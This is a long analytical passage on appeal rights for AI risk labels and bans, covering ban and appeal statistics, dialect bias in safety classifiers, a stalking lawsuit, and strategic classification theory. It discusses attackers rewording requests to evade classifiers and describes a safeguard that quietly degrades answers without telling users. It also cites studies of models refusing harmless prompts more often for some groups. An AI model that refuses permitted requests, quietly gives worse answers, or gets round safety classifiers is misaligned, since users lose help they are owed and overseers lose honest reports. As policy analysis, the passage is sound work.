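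The company could delay a notice when it has reported a user to the police and telling the user would put someone in danger. It would have to record why, and the outside reviewer should check the delay every 30 days. The report would stay secret, as a bank's report does, but only temporarily.

Vulnerability labels need less secrecy. The novelist should normally see her whole safety summary. If showing a note might hurt someone in a crisis, a trained person could explain it instead. The second tier's 30-day expiry would also suit most of these notes, because a person's state of mind can change quickly.

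If an appeal succeeds at any tier, the company should reverse both the label and its consequences. As the Ibrahim case shows, the company would have to find later decisions that relied on the mistake. It should also refund any subscription time the user lost.

### A recruiter's ban for "cyber abuse"

In the OpenAI community forum post *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a cybersecurity recruiter who posts as tanwe described a case that would fall in the third tier. The following is the recruiter's own account.

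The recruiter was filling jobs for people who test companies' defences by attacking them with permission. To screen candidates, the recruiter pasted their résumés into ChatGPT and asked it to summarise or classify them. The résumés contained phrases such as "exploit development" and "attack automation" because the candidates had done that work for earlier clients. OpenAI then closed the account for "Cyber Abuse".

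The recruiter appealed, but OpenAI's reply upheld the decision and said it would consider no more appeals. Other users had quoted the same sentence, so the recruiter doubted that anyone had read the file. The recruiter asked for a human review and offered job postings, hiring records, proof of who owned the account's domain and the prompts. An OpenAI representative moved the matter to a private support ticket and closed the thread. The outcome isn't public, and OpenAI may have had evidence that the recruiter didn't mention or didn't know about.

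Under the tiered procedure, the problem might never have led to a closure. The first flagged résumé would have triggered a fallback and a notice that the category was "cyber". The recruiter could have explained that the text was a candidate's work history. If the flags had continued and led to an account-level label, the second notice would have pointed to the résumés. The recruiter could then have sent a job posting, and an employee reading the conversation would have seen a request to sort candidates.

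If OpenAI had closed the account anyway, the right result would depend on what else was in the file:

- If the file contained only résumés and requests to summarise them, the reviewer should reopen the account and refund the lost time. The recruiter's evidence answers the accusation completely.
- If it also contained requests to get an exploit working, OpenAI should name them in its summary. Job postings wouldn't explain those messages, but the recruiter might be able to show that a colleague or an intruder had sent them.
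- If it contained a link to a known group of attackers, OpenAI could keep its method secret. The recruiter would learn the general suspicion and the dates, and the advocate would test whether the link was strong or came from something innocent, such as a shared office network.

The procedure only needs the same person to review the recruiter's evidence and OpenAI's evidence. It doesn't need to assume that the recruiter is telling the truth. Nothing in the public account shows that such a review happened.

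In *Pro 20x Account Deactivated Due to Potential Guardrail False Positives*, another thread on the same forum, a user said OpenAI had approved them for trusted access to its cyber tools before it closed their account. Others reported losing accounts in late June, and one said OpenAI rejected their appeal within ten minutes. OpenAI staff replied that they were investigating the bans. OpenAI later restored one user's account, apologized and admitted the closure was a mistake, but it did not restore the account's paid subscription.

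These posts show that OpenAI sometimes reverses a closure after looking again, but not how common mistaken bans are, because people whose bans were deserved can post too and most users never post. A reviewer may have read an appeal even if the rejection came quickly, but a short explanation of what the reviewer had checked would make the rejection much easier to trust.

### Unseen evidence and revealing outcomes

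Supporters of full rights object that people can't answer evidence they haven't seen, and the objection is a strong one. A summary may leave out the one detail that would let a user recognise a mistake. For example, a user told only about "coordinated activity in March" may not realise that the company has confused their office network with somebody else's. The person writing the summary can't always tell which detail matters, because only the user knows the innocent explanation.

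An advocate reduces this problem but doesn't solve it. They can notice that a connection is weak, but can't freely ask the user about it. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a US government watchdog, noted in *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Terrorist Watchlist Report* (2025) that people similarly struggle to contest a listing when they can't see the classified information behind it.

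The best reply is that AI companies should have much less to hide than intelligence agencies. They don't usually have informants whose lives depend on secrecy, and much of their evidence is messages the user sent. Most users will get something close to full rights if a company withholds the decisive reason only in rare cases, but if it does so routinely, the objection succeeds and the procedure gives users little more than the letters in *Latif* did. The outside reviewer should therefore publish how often each company withholds the decisive reason.

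People who want to keep labels internal object that even the outcome of an appeal, given without reasons, reveals something. For example, an attacker whose appeal succeeds learns that a cover story worked. However much this helps attackers in practice, the tiers limit the risk by giving no individual rulings on single requests, where attackers could easily test many variations. A user whose account has been closed also already knows that the company suspects something.

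A better objection to the third tier is that it would take too much time and money. British closed hearings are slow even though there are few of them, and an AI company may close many more accounts than that. Most closures wouldn't need an advocate, since the company could show the user the messages that caused them. But spammers and fraudsters would appeal too, and the company would need a quick way to reject appeals from accounts that plainly exist for abuse. An automated check could repeat the original mistake and reject a legitimate user's appeal.

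The company's reviewers may also simply agree with the company, because they see all of its evidence but hear from a user who is partly guessing. The outside reviewer could test for this by mixing files with known mistakes into their ordinary cases, such as harmless résumés labelled as cyber abuse. If the company's reviewers uphold most of those labels, the procedure isn't working, and the outside reviewer can publish that result without revealing anything about a real user or a secret detection method.

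## How often labels are wrong and how much appeals correct

The benefit of any of these procedures depends on how many labels are wrong and how many labeled users appeal. In an invented example, an AI service has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 100 are abusive. Its classifier flags 90% of the abusive accounts and 0.1% of the others, so it flags 90 accounts correctly and about 1,000 wrongly. The classifier is right about 99.9% of harmless accounts, but about 92% of its flags are wrong because there are almost 10,000 harmless accounts for every abusive one.

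Suppose also that 30% of the wrongly flagged users appeal and that reviewers decide 95% of appeals correctly. About 300 harmless users appeal, and 285 get their accounts back. Another 715 stay restricted, 700 because they never appealed and 15 because reviewers wrongly rejected their appeals.

### Changing the base rate and the appeal rate

The share of flags that are wrong depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of all users or requests that really are of the kind the label describes. Let *b* be the base rate, *r* the share of abusive accounts that the classifier catches, and *f* the share of harmless accounts that it flags. The share of flags that are wrong is then

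*f*(1 − *b*) / [*f*(1 − *b*) + *rb*].

The table keeps the same classifier and changes only the number of abusive accounts.

| Abusive accounts per million | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1,000 | 99% |
| 100 | 90 | 1,000 | 92% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 999 | 53% |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 990 | 10% |

The number of wrongly flagged people barely changes with the number of abusive accounts. A company with 10,000 abusive accounts per million could truthfully report that about 90% of its flags are correct, but it would restrict almost as many harmless users as a company with ten abusive accounts per million. Accuracy figures are therefore hard to interpret unless the company also publishes how many people it flagged.

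The number of wrongly flagged users who get their accounts back depends on the appeal rate. If only 5% of them appeal, reviewers restore about 48 accounts, and if 60% do, they restore 570. At the original appeal rate, perfect reviewers would restore 300 accounts instead of 285. A company would therefore correct many more mistakes by telling users about their labels and making appeals easy than by training its reviewers better. The appeal rate is probably close to zero for labels that users don't know about, such as a quietly lowered threshold.

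### Anthropic's bans, appeals and overturns

Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it bans, the appeals it receives and the bans it reverses. The earliest figures cover the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025), and the latest run to June 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The overturn rate is the share of appeals that lead to a reversal of the original decision.

| Half-year | Bans | Appeals | Overturns | Appeals per 100 bans | Overturn rate |
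|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6% |

Anthropic's bans and the appeals against them both rose almost eightfold in the first half of 2026, while the number of bans overturned rose about 25-fold. Anthropic doesn't explain that last increase. Its systems may have made more mistakes, or its reviewers may have become more willing to admit them. A single faulty detection rule that wrongly closed tens of thousands of accounts could also produce this pattern.

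Anthropic's appeal figures don't show what share of its bans are mistaken, because there are only 3.5 appeals for every 100 bans. About 10.6% of appeals succeed. Applying that rate to all bans gives 1.2 million wrongful bans in six months, which would be accurate only if people who appeal were typical of everyone Anthropic bans. Dividing overturns by bans gives an error rate of only 0.4%, but this requires every wrongly banned user to appeal and win. Neither assumption is plausible with so few appeals.

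An overturn rate can badly misrepresent how often flags are wrong, because it depends on who appeals. In the invented service, 92% of the classifier's flags are wrong. If flagged abusers appeal as often as flagged harmless users, about 327 people appeal and reviewers restore about 286 accounts, an overturn rate of 88%. If all 90 flagged abusers appeal because they have nothing to lose, but only 5% of the flagged harmless users do, reviewers restore about 52 of 140 accounts. The overturn rate then falls to 37%, even though the classifier hasn't changed.

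Anthropic's totals also mix different kinds of ban. In its report on the first half of 2025, Anthropic (2025) mentioned only Usage Policy violations. Six months later, Anthropic (2026) also named its terms of service and its Supported Region Policy, which limits where people may use its products. The company may have closed accounts on these grounds earlier without saying so. A ban for living in an unsupported country can be correct under the policy even if nobody thinks the user is dangerous.

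The overturn rate for danger labels could differ greatly from the overall rate, depending on the mix of appeals. Suppose that 300,000 of the 398,000 appeals in early 2026 came from people banned over their location, and that Anthropic reversed 2% of those bans (the 300,000 and the 2% are invented). The other 98,000 appeals would account for 36,000 of the overturns, or about 37%. If most of the mistakes were instead in location bans, the rate for danger labels could be far below 10%. Anthropic could settle this by reporting bans, appeals and overturns separately for each ground.

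Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans in six months. Reviewers probably restored some abusive accounts by mistake, but it would be surprising if most of the 42,000 were abusive. That many reversals justify an appeals procedure even if the error rate turns out to be low.

### What OpenAI and Google report

OpenAI and Google don't publish comparable figures in their main transparency reporting. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists totals for government requests and child-safety reports, including 126,597 reports to the US clearinghouse for missing and exploited children in the first half of 2026, but no totals for bans or appeals.

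OpenAI also reports to the European Union under the Digital Services Act, an EU law that lets users challenge platforms' moderation decisions. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* refers readers to separate spreadsheets for complaint data. These cover only EU users, and OpenAI groups warnings with suspensions, so the totals would be hard to compare with Anthropic's. Google's EU report for the first half of 2025 covers Search, Maps, Play, Shopping and YouTube, but not its Gemini assistant.

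Even complete appeal figures would miss some corrections. A reply signed "Mark G." in the OpenAI community forum thread *Banned for no reason, terrible support* said that OpenAI had reported resolving a mass suspension of accounts on 5 July 2026. It suggested that some users' appeals might have gone through before the wider fix. If a company rejects an appeal and later restores the account in a bulk fix, its appeal statistics could still count the ban as correct.

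### Appeals on social media

Social media companies receive far more appeals, and EU law requires them to publish the results. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally after the law took effect. That is about three times Anthropic's latest rate, but the two rates largely measure different things, because the platforms' figures include appeals over single posts and product listings as well as accounts.

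Reversal rates also vary widely between companies. In a personal blog post, *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, Maynard compiled the official reports for the second half of 2025. Very large platforms that disclosed outcomes wholly or partly reversed their decisions in 39.1% of 45.3 million complaints. The rate was 93.5% at the shopping site SHEIN, 46.2% at TikTok, 11.8% at Snapchat and 9.6% at YouTube.

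These rates are a poor guide to which platform makes more mistakes. The platforms also have to report the precision of their automated moderation, which is the share of flagged items that break the rules. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the figures for the same half-year. TikTok reported a precision of 97.6%, so by its own account 2.4% of its flags were wrong. YouTube reported 86.4% for users' posts, which implies that almost 14% were wrong. Yet TikTok reversed its decision in nearly five times as large a share of complaints as YouTube did.

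A platform can reverse almost half of the decisions that users appeal while making mistakes in only a few percent of all its decisions, if mainly the people with good cases complain. TikTok reported about 259 million moderation actions taken on its own initiative under its terms, and decided about 15.4 million complaints. It reversed its decision in 46.2% of those complaints, or about 7.1 million, which is equal to about 2.8% of the actions. This percentage is rough because some complaints probably concerned other kinds of action.

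The precision figures are self-reported, and some of the underlying data are doubtful. Trujillo and colleagues found problems with consistency and completeness at all eight platforms they examined. YouTube, for example, reported that its automated moderation caught 0.15% of the user content it should have caught, but 99.96% of the advertisements. Users would have the same doubts about an AI company's published false positive rate if the company didn't explain how it measured the rate.

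Very few people take a dispute outside the company. Maynard counted 14,989 disputes submitted to independent settlement bodies in the second half of 2025, about one for every 3,000 internal complaints that platforms decided. Platforms lost 85.5% of the 7,770 disputes that the bodies decided. According to the Commission, the bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the closed cases involving Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025.

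Appeals Centre Europe, a settlement body in Dublin, received 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026 and issued decisions in more than 10,000, according to RTÉ. In an earlier period, it ruled for users in more than three-quarters of its decisions, RTÉ reported in *Nudity, bullying and hate speech among complaints to social media appeals body*. People who take a dispute this far probably have unusually strong cases, and the reviewers may lack evidence that would support the platform. Appeals Centre Europe says in its *Transparency Report* (2026) that in the vast majority of account suspensions, platforms are "unable or unwilling" to supply the content it needs for an independent review.

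An outside reviewer of AI labels would face the same problem unless a law or contract required the company to hand over the file. If the reviewer ruled for the user whenever the company sent nothing, the overturn rate would partly measure how often companies fail to respond.

Open appeals also attract weak complaints. Maynard counted about 1.65 million suspensions of users for manifestly unfounded complaints in the half-year, almost all by YouTube. That is twice the number of suspensions for repeatedly posting manifestly illegal content. This gives some support to companies' worry about being flooded with complaints, although YouTube itself decided which complaints were unfounded.

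### Fable's false positives since June 2026

No appeal statistics exist for Anthropic's fallbacks, because users can't formally appeal them. The best available evidence is how often fallbacks happen, which Anthropic put at under 5% of sessions when Fable 5 launched in June 2026. A session can contain many requests. If each session had ten requests, and every request were equally likely to be flagged, a 5% session rate would mean the classifiers stopped about one request in 200.

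Some of the flagged requests really did ask for dangerous help, so this fallback rate is not a false positive rate. The rate also varies with the type of task. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, saw Fable fall back on roughly 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, which combines ten tests of economically useful work. The testers were measuring the model, so nearly all of these fallbacks restricted people who meant no harm.

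The stricter cybersecurity classifier of 1 July made false positives more common, but Anthropic didn't say by how much.

Anthropic launched Fable with almost all biology questions blocked, then loosened the restriction. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published on 7 August, reports that an update cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. After the update, Fable could help people interpret lab results, understand symptoms and study biology, but it still passed dual-use questions to a fallback.

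Anthropic made the change by rewriting the rules for what the classifier blocks and describing harmless uses in more detail. It asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, then retrained the classifier on new examples. It also checked that the new version would still generally catch harmful and dual-use research.

If that check was sound, at least 85% of the earlier biology fallbacks in Anthropic's tests were unnecessary by its own later standard. A user who asked Fable about a cholesterol result in June had little chance of winning a dispute, because the block was broad by design. The update helped that user and everyone with similar questions at once, which is good evidence that recalibration is the right remedy for request-level labels. But the update took about two months, and users had no way to require it.

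On its current help page for Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, Anthropic still says it is working towards "fewer false positives than there are today". It could measure its progress fairly easily, because it keeps all Fable traffic for 30 days, partly to identify false positives. Experts could review a random sample of 1,000 flagged requests and estimate the share that were harmless to within about three percentage points, though they would have to judge what each user wanted.

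### Whose requests get blocked

An average can also hide large differences between groups of users. Older research found that hate-speech classifiers penalised African American English. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), which reviews this work, describes a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues in which models were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in that dialect. The problem came partly from the people who had labelled the training data. They were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when researchers told them its likely dialect.

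The same problem can affect newer filters. *Not Safe for All* (2026) tested the safety systems of image generators with prompts in five English dialects. A filter called PromptGuard interfered with about 44% of harmless prompts in African American English, compared with about 20% in standard American English. Another text filter had a gap of 28 percentage points for Chicano English. Adding a similar number of typing errors to standard English didn't produce the same effect, so the filters weren't simply reacting to unfamiliar spelling. But the gap was near zero for Indian English, and one safety method, SLD, interfered with less than 1% of harmless prompts in African American English.

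Errors of this kind could affect vulnerability labels too. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) examined models that detect emotions in text. One of them, SpanEmo, had a false positive rate of 25% on text with few features of African American English and 60% on text with many. A service that looked for distress or anger in a similar way could intervene more often in conversations with Black users who were calm.

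An AI may also treat users worse because of what they say about themselves. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) tested three models, all now old, by putting short user biographies before 1,817 multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. Claude 3 Opus refused almost 11% of the questions when the biography described a foreign user with little education and limited English, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. GPT-4 and Llama 3 showed no such increase in refusals, but they were less accurate for these users on some questions.

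*Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) analysed over 24,000 responses from two smaller open models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B. For the same task, some prompts stated that the user was Black, Singaporean or white, while others gave the instruction in dialect without stating an identity. The models refused more often when the prompt stated that the user was Black. When the instruction was in dialect, refusals fell almost to zero and the answers were less sanitised. The study used scripted dialect phrases, not real users' writing, so the result may not carry over to ordinary conversations.

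Some apparent bias comes from the tests themselves. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) found that one model, GLM, wrongly flagged 10.4% of non-hateful statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. Eight of its 13 false positives about Black people involved reclaimed slurs, and the test had no equivalent sentences for some other groups. On sentences that differed only in the group named, GLM's excess error rate for statements about Black people shrank to 3.6 percentage points.

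That finding changes the explanation for a false positive more than its effect on the user. Someone who uses a reclaimed slur in a friendly conversation gets flagged whether the model reacts to the word or to the group. Other false positives are harder to excuse. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.3% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people and 11.5% of those that mentioned Latinos. A related model refused to respond to the sentence "Judaism is my heritage and my identity."

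None of these studies tested the systems that Anthropic or OpenAI use to flag accounts for hacking or biology, and ordinary refusals differ from classifier blocks. The studies give good reason to suspect that risk labels are wrong more often for some groups than for others, but they can't show which groups of Claude or ChatGPT users those are. The companies could find out by running matched requests in different dialects and languages through their classifiers, and they could publish the results.

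Appeals may widen an existing gap between groups in how often people are wrongly flagged. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of one group and 0.2% of another. If 30% of the wrongly flagged people in the first group appeal but only 10% in the second, and reviewers are right 95% of the time for both groups, about 0.07% of the first group and 0.18% of the second remain wrongly flagged. The second group's rate was twice the first's before appeals and is about two and a half times as high afterward.

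### A ban that OpenAI reversed

Appeals can also restore accounts that should have stayed closed. In April 2026, a woman identified as Jane Doe sued OpenAI in San Francisco over its handling of her former boyfriend's account. The details below come from the *Complaint* (2026) filed by her lawyers, Edelson PC, and the allegations have not gone to trial.

The man believed he had discovered a cure for sleep apnea and that powerful people were watching him. He used ChatGPT to write official-looking psychological reports about Doe and sent them to her family, friends and colleagues. On 28 August 2025, OpenAI closed his account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity. He appealed, and the company rejected the appeal the same day, saying it had carefully reviewed the account and would consider no more requests. The next day it wrote that it had "incorrectly deactivated" his access, and apologised.

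Over the following days he sent OpenAI a link to one of his reports, which gave Doe's full name, and a message that began "I NEED HELP VERY FAST". OpenAI's staff treated this as a problem with his subscription. In November, Doe told the company that he was stalking her and asked it to ban him permanently. It called her report "extremely serious and troubling", but she heard nothing further. Police arrested him in January 2026 after he sent her several threats. Prosecutors charged him with four felony counts of communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. A court later found him incompetent to stand trial.

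The complaint is less clear about what OpenAI's reviewer could have known in August. It states that the account contained conversations titled "Violence list expansion" and "Fetal suffocation calculation" when the reviewer restored it. But Doe has no direct access to the user's chats, and the complaint traces both titles to a screenshot he sent her around 25 September, almost four weeks after the reviewer restored the account. The conversations may not have existed when OpenAI reviewed it.

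The label may also have been wrong. The complaint lists files about hundreds of millions of babies suffocating in the womb, which was part of his theory about breathing, and a classifier could conceivably have mistaken them for a discussion of mass killing. A reviewer who checked only for weapons might then have correctly removed the label but missed a stalker. Before restoring an account, a reviewer therefore needs to check whether anything else in the file justifies a restriction.

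In their *Ex Parte Application for TRO* (2026), Doe's lawyers asked the court for a temporary restraining order that would keep the man off all OpenAI products and make the company check for new accounts. A judge ordered on 13 April that the account stay blocked until a hearing set for 6 May, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. OpenAI responded that it had continued to improve ChatGPT's responses "in sensitive moments" with the help of mental health clinicians, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*.

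The order concerned the man's account, but he was not a defendant. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a law blog, relayed a research assistant's report that OpenAI raised his free-speech rights at the hearing but the court didn't discuss them. In an ordinary appeal, by contrast, the company hears from the user but not from anyone the user may be threatening. Doe learned of the August appeal only because the man copied her on his emails.

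One case can't show how often reviewers make this mistake, but the invented service illustrates the tradeoff. If 30% of the 90 flagged abusers appeal, and reviewers wrongly accept 5% of those appeals, the service restores one or two abusive accounts along with 285 harmless ones. The appeals do more good than harm unless restoring an abusive account is more than about 210 times as harmful as leaving a harmless one closed. Restoring the account of a stalker or someone building a weapon could well be that harmful, though less so if they can open another account anyway.

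For these categories, a company could require two reviewers to agree before it restores an account. If the reviewers made mistakes independently, the service would restore about 271 harmless accounts instead of 285, but it would restore an abusive account in only about one of every 15 such rounds of appeals. In practice, two reviewers reading the same file will often make the same mistake, so the benefit would be smaller. Still, under this rule, the account whose appeal OpenAI rejected on 28 August would have stayed closed on the 29th unless a second reviewer had also wanted to restore it.

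## Whether telling users about a label helps people evade it

Any appeal procedure requires a company to tell users something about their labels, and some of those users will be attackers. The main safety objection to disclosure is that it makes it easier for attackers to evade their labels. How serious this is depends on what the company discloses and how much attackers can already learn by using the service.

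### What each right would reveal

An access right could let users see that a label exists, its category, the evidence behind it, and the score and threshold. A dispute right would also reveal how the dispute ended. Anthropic's visible fallbacks on Fable are a useful baseline because everyone who triggers one, including attackers, already sees the notice.

| What the company reveals | Does a visible fallback already show it? | What an attacker gains | What a harmless user gains |
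|---|---|---|---|
| That a label exists | Yes for a request, no for an account | Nothing new about a request, but a warning to abandon a labelled account | An explanation for worse answers |
| The category | Yes, directly or by inference | Almost nothing | A hint about what to clarify |
| The evidence | No | A guide to which messages or files drew attention | A chance to spot an intruder's message or a misread story |
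| The score and threshold | No | A measure of how close each attempt came | Very little |
| The outcome of a dispute | No | Confirmation that a cover story worked | Restored access |

Telling users that a single request was flagged, and under which category, would give attackers almost no new information. Anthropic already names the model that answered after a fallback. Of the flagged requests, only those about hacking go to Opus 4.8, so a user who sees that name can work out the category. Developers receive the category directly.

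Published research discussed in *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* has shown that attackers can learn from whether a classifier blocks their attempts. They would learn more from a score, because it would also show how close each attempt came to succeeding. But a score would do little to help a harmless user like the network administrator, who couldn't use it to prove who runs the server. A company can therefore keep scores and thresholds secret without being much less fair to users.

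Showing users the evidence behind a label is a harder case, because it can greatly help both legitimate users and attackers. The novelist can't correct her safety summary without knowing which passage it came from, and someone whose account an intruder used needs to see the intruder's messages. But an attacker who saw the same kind of evidence would learn which of a hundred messages had drawn attention. This conflict is smallest for a short request, where the user already knows what the classifier read, and greatest for a label based on weeks of activity.

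Knowing that an account has been labeled can also help an attacker. If Anthropic told a scammer that their account had enhanced filters, the scammer could move to a new account. But a scammer whose messages keep failing will probably suspect a restriction anyway, so not telling users helps mostly until the filters start blocking messages. After that, it mainly keeps harmless users from understanding why their messages are blocked.

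### A rule that people adapt to

Computer scientists study this kind of gaming under the name strategic classification. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) modelled it in *Strategic Classification* as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. Contestant studies the rule and can then change what Jury will see, but every change takes money or effort. Jury wants to judge people correctly by their original characteristics, so it needs a rule that still works after Contestant has responded.

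The paper's opening example is a school that wants to admit promising students. Studies have found that children do better at school when their parents own more books, so the number of books at home looks like a useful predictor. But if the school announced that it counted books, parents could buy an attic full of books and never read them.

In the model, a rule *f* gives 1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection, and *c*(*x*, *y*) is the cost of changing characteristics *x* into *y*. Contestant chooses the *y* that maximises

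*f*(*y*) − *c*(*x*, *y*).

Acceptance raises *f* from −1 to 1, so a rejected person makes a change only if it costs less than 2. Jury predicts these responses and picks the rule that will be right most often after everyone has responded.

For an AI service, acceptance means getting an answer without a label. An attacker who rewords a request to avoid a label loses time and may get a less useful answer, which can be a much larger loss. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam from a Brazilian social network, where a spammer could remove a link to malware, but the message would then serve no purpose. Their method beat a standard classifier even when spammers did little gaming and the estimates of what they would lose by gaming were partly wrong.

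This suggests that disclosure weakens some classifiers more than others. If a classifier reacts mainly to wording, an attacker who learns this can change the wording and still get the same help. If it reacts to the dangerous content, the attacker has to give up some of that content to avoid the label.

### Lowering a threshold from 0.7 to 0.6

Suppose a classifier flags requests that score above 0.7, and informed attackers can reword a request to lower its score by 0.1 (these figures are invented). An attacker rewords a request that would have scored 0.75, so it scores 0.65 and gets an answer. If the provider anticipates this and lowers the threshold to 0.6, the classifier flags the reworded request too.

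Lowering the threshold also affects harmless users. Suppose that in every million requests, 2,000 harmless ones score between 0.6 and 0.7. Lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.6 flags all of them, even though the people who sent them never changed their behavior to evade the classifier. If the lower threshold catches 20 attackers who would otherwise have escaped, the provider flags 100 more harmless requests for each additional attacker caught.

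Some harmless users could reword their requests as well. A security engineer who scores 0.65 might add context and drop to 0.55. The people who remain flagged will mostly be those who don't know how to do this or never expected to have to.

Telling users about labels would account for only some of the 2,000 harmless requests flagged, because attackers adapt even when a company explains nothing. Suppose they can cut their scores by 0.08 by watching for fallbacks, and a written reason lets them cut another 0.02. The provider would need a threshold of 0.62 without the reason and 0.60 with it. If the 2,000 requests are spread evenly between 0.60 and 0.70, the provider would flag 1,600 of them anyway, and giving the reason would add 400. A company that opposes giving reasons on safety grounds needs evidence about the effect of the reasons themselves, which in this example is the additional 400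 flags.

Anthropic made a change similar to the drop in the threshold in the summer of 2026, when it tightened Fable's cyber classifier after the Amazon researchers' bypass. Harmless programmers were worse off because other people had gotten past the safeguards. But there is no public evidence that the researchers needed the fallback notices to find the bypass, so the episode doesn't show that the notices were to blame.

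Providers can't always calculate the best response to gaming. Hardt and colleagues found efficient methods for when the costs of gaming have a simple structure, like the price of extra books. For costs in general, they proved that even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so probably no efficient method exists. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) showed that, under a standard assumption in computer science, no efficient general method exists even for finding a rule that no small change would improve. An AI company can still adjust its classifiers after it sees new attacks, but it can't simply compute a threshold that will stay right once users have adapted.

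### The burden on people who deserve a good result

*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) examines the harm such adjustments do to everyone else. It defines a rule's social burden as the average effort or expense deserving people would need to get the result they deserve. In lending, for example, even creditworthy people open extra credit lines purely to improve their scores.

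In the threshold example, suppose it takes a harmless user one minute of rewording to cut a score by 0.01. The 2,000 newly flagged users would need about five minutes each on average, or 167 hours in total. Harmless users who already scored above 0.7 would each need another ten minutes.

Milli and colleagues proved that this tradeoff is unavoidable under fairly general assumptions, chiefly that people must always spend some effort or money to look better but none to look worse. Whenever an institution uses a stricter rule to gain accuracy against gaming, the social burden rises. At one extreme, the institution ignores gaming. At the other, it guards against gaming as well as it can, however much this burdens deserving people. Milli and colleagues argue that the right rule usually lies between these extremes.

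They also found that the burden can fall more heavily on disadvantaged groups, and that the gap widens as the institution becomes more accurate. They illustrated this with FICO credit scores. With risk labels, the burden of spending extra time rewording would probably fall most heavily on people who write in a second language or in a dialect that classifiers misread more often.

Giving users a short reason could reduce this burden. A security engineer who knows that the category was "cyber" can explain the project. Without that information, the engineer may see only a worse answer and spend an hour rewriting the wrong part of the request. Disclosure may force a provider to set a stricter threshold, but it also makes that threshold easier for harmless people to meet.

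### When secrecy hurts the company

Many companies respond to gaming by keeping their rules secret. Hardt and colleagues called secrecy "not a robust solution", because information leaks and outsiders can infer a rule from its results.

In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) found that secrecy can make a company's decisions less accurate. They defined the "price of opacity" as the company's error rate when users have to guess its rule, minus its error rate when they know the rule. When this difference is positive, the company would make fewer errors by publishing the rule.

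A simulation tested the effect of keeping a lender's decision rule secret, using 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, a website where people lend to one another. The rule was designed to withstand gaming by people who know it. Applicants who weren't told the rule tried to infer it from other people's results, then changed details such as the amount they asked for. Secrecy lowered the lender's accuracy by about nine percentage points when applicants had seen only a few results, and by about four points when each had seen 4,096.

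One applicant in the simulation would have got a loan if she had left her application unchanged. But the lender had rejected all but one of her connections, so she misjudged the rule, changed her application, and lost the loan. Applicants with few connections generally did worse when the rule was secret because they had fewer examples to learn from. Penetration testers may face a similar inequality, since someone at a large firm can ask colleagues which requests usually get through, while a self-taught tester has to guess.

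Small misunderstandings can have large effects because people who adapt their requests tend to stop as soon as they think they are safe. Suppose users believe that requests are flagged above a score of 0.62, when the real threshold is 0.60. Everyone who rewords a request until it scores 0.61 will still get flagged. This mistake hurts both the users and the provider if most of these people are harmless, but it helps the provider if most are attackers.

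That difference limits what the loan study can show about danger labels. Many people who adapt to a lender's rule are good borrowers, and the study counts all wrong decisions equally. Among people who repeatedly reword requests for malware, attackers may be much more common, and missing one may matter more than thousands of unnecessary fallbacks. Ghalme and colleagues also found cases where the price of opacity was negative, which means secrecy sometimes helps even by their measure. Their result is a better guide to labels that affect many harmless people and prevent moderate harm, such as age labels.

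### The hidden limits on Fable 5

The clearest real example of a secret safeguard comes from Anthropic's release of Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. The launch post listed three areas that the model's classifiers covered: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using one model's answers to train another). Anthropic promised to tell users whenever a request in these areas fell back to Opus 4.8. The post didn't mention a fourth area, frontier language model development, which appeared only in the system card, a 319-page document of safety disclosures.

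Willison (2026) reproduced the passage from the system card in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. The safeguard covered requests such as designing chips for machine learning or building the infrastructure to train a large model on many computers. Fable would still answer, but Anthropic would make the answer less effective, which it could do by changing the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity or using a version with a small amount of extra training. The user would not be able to see that this had happened. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

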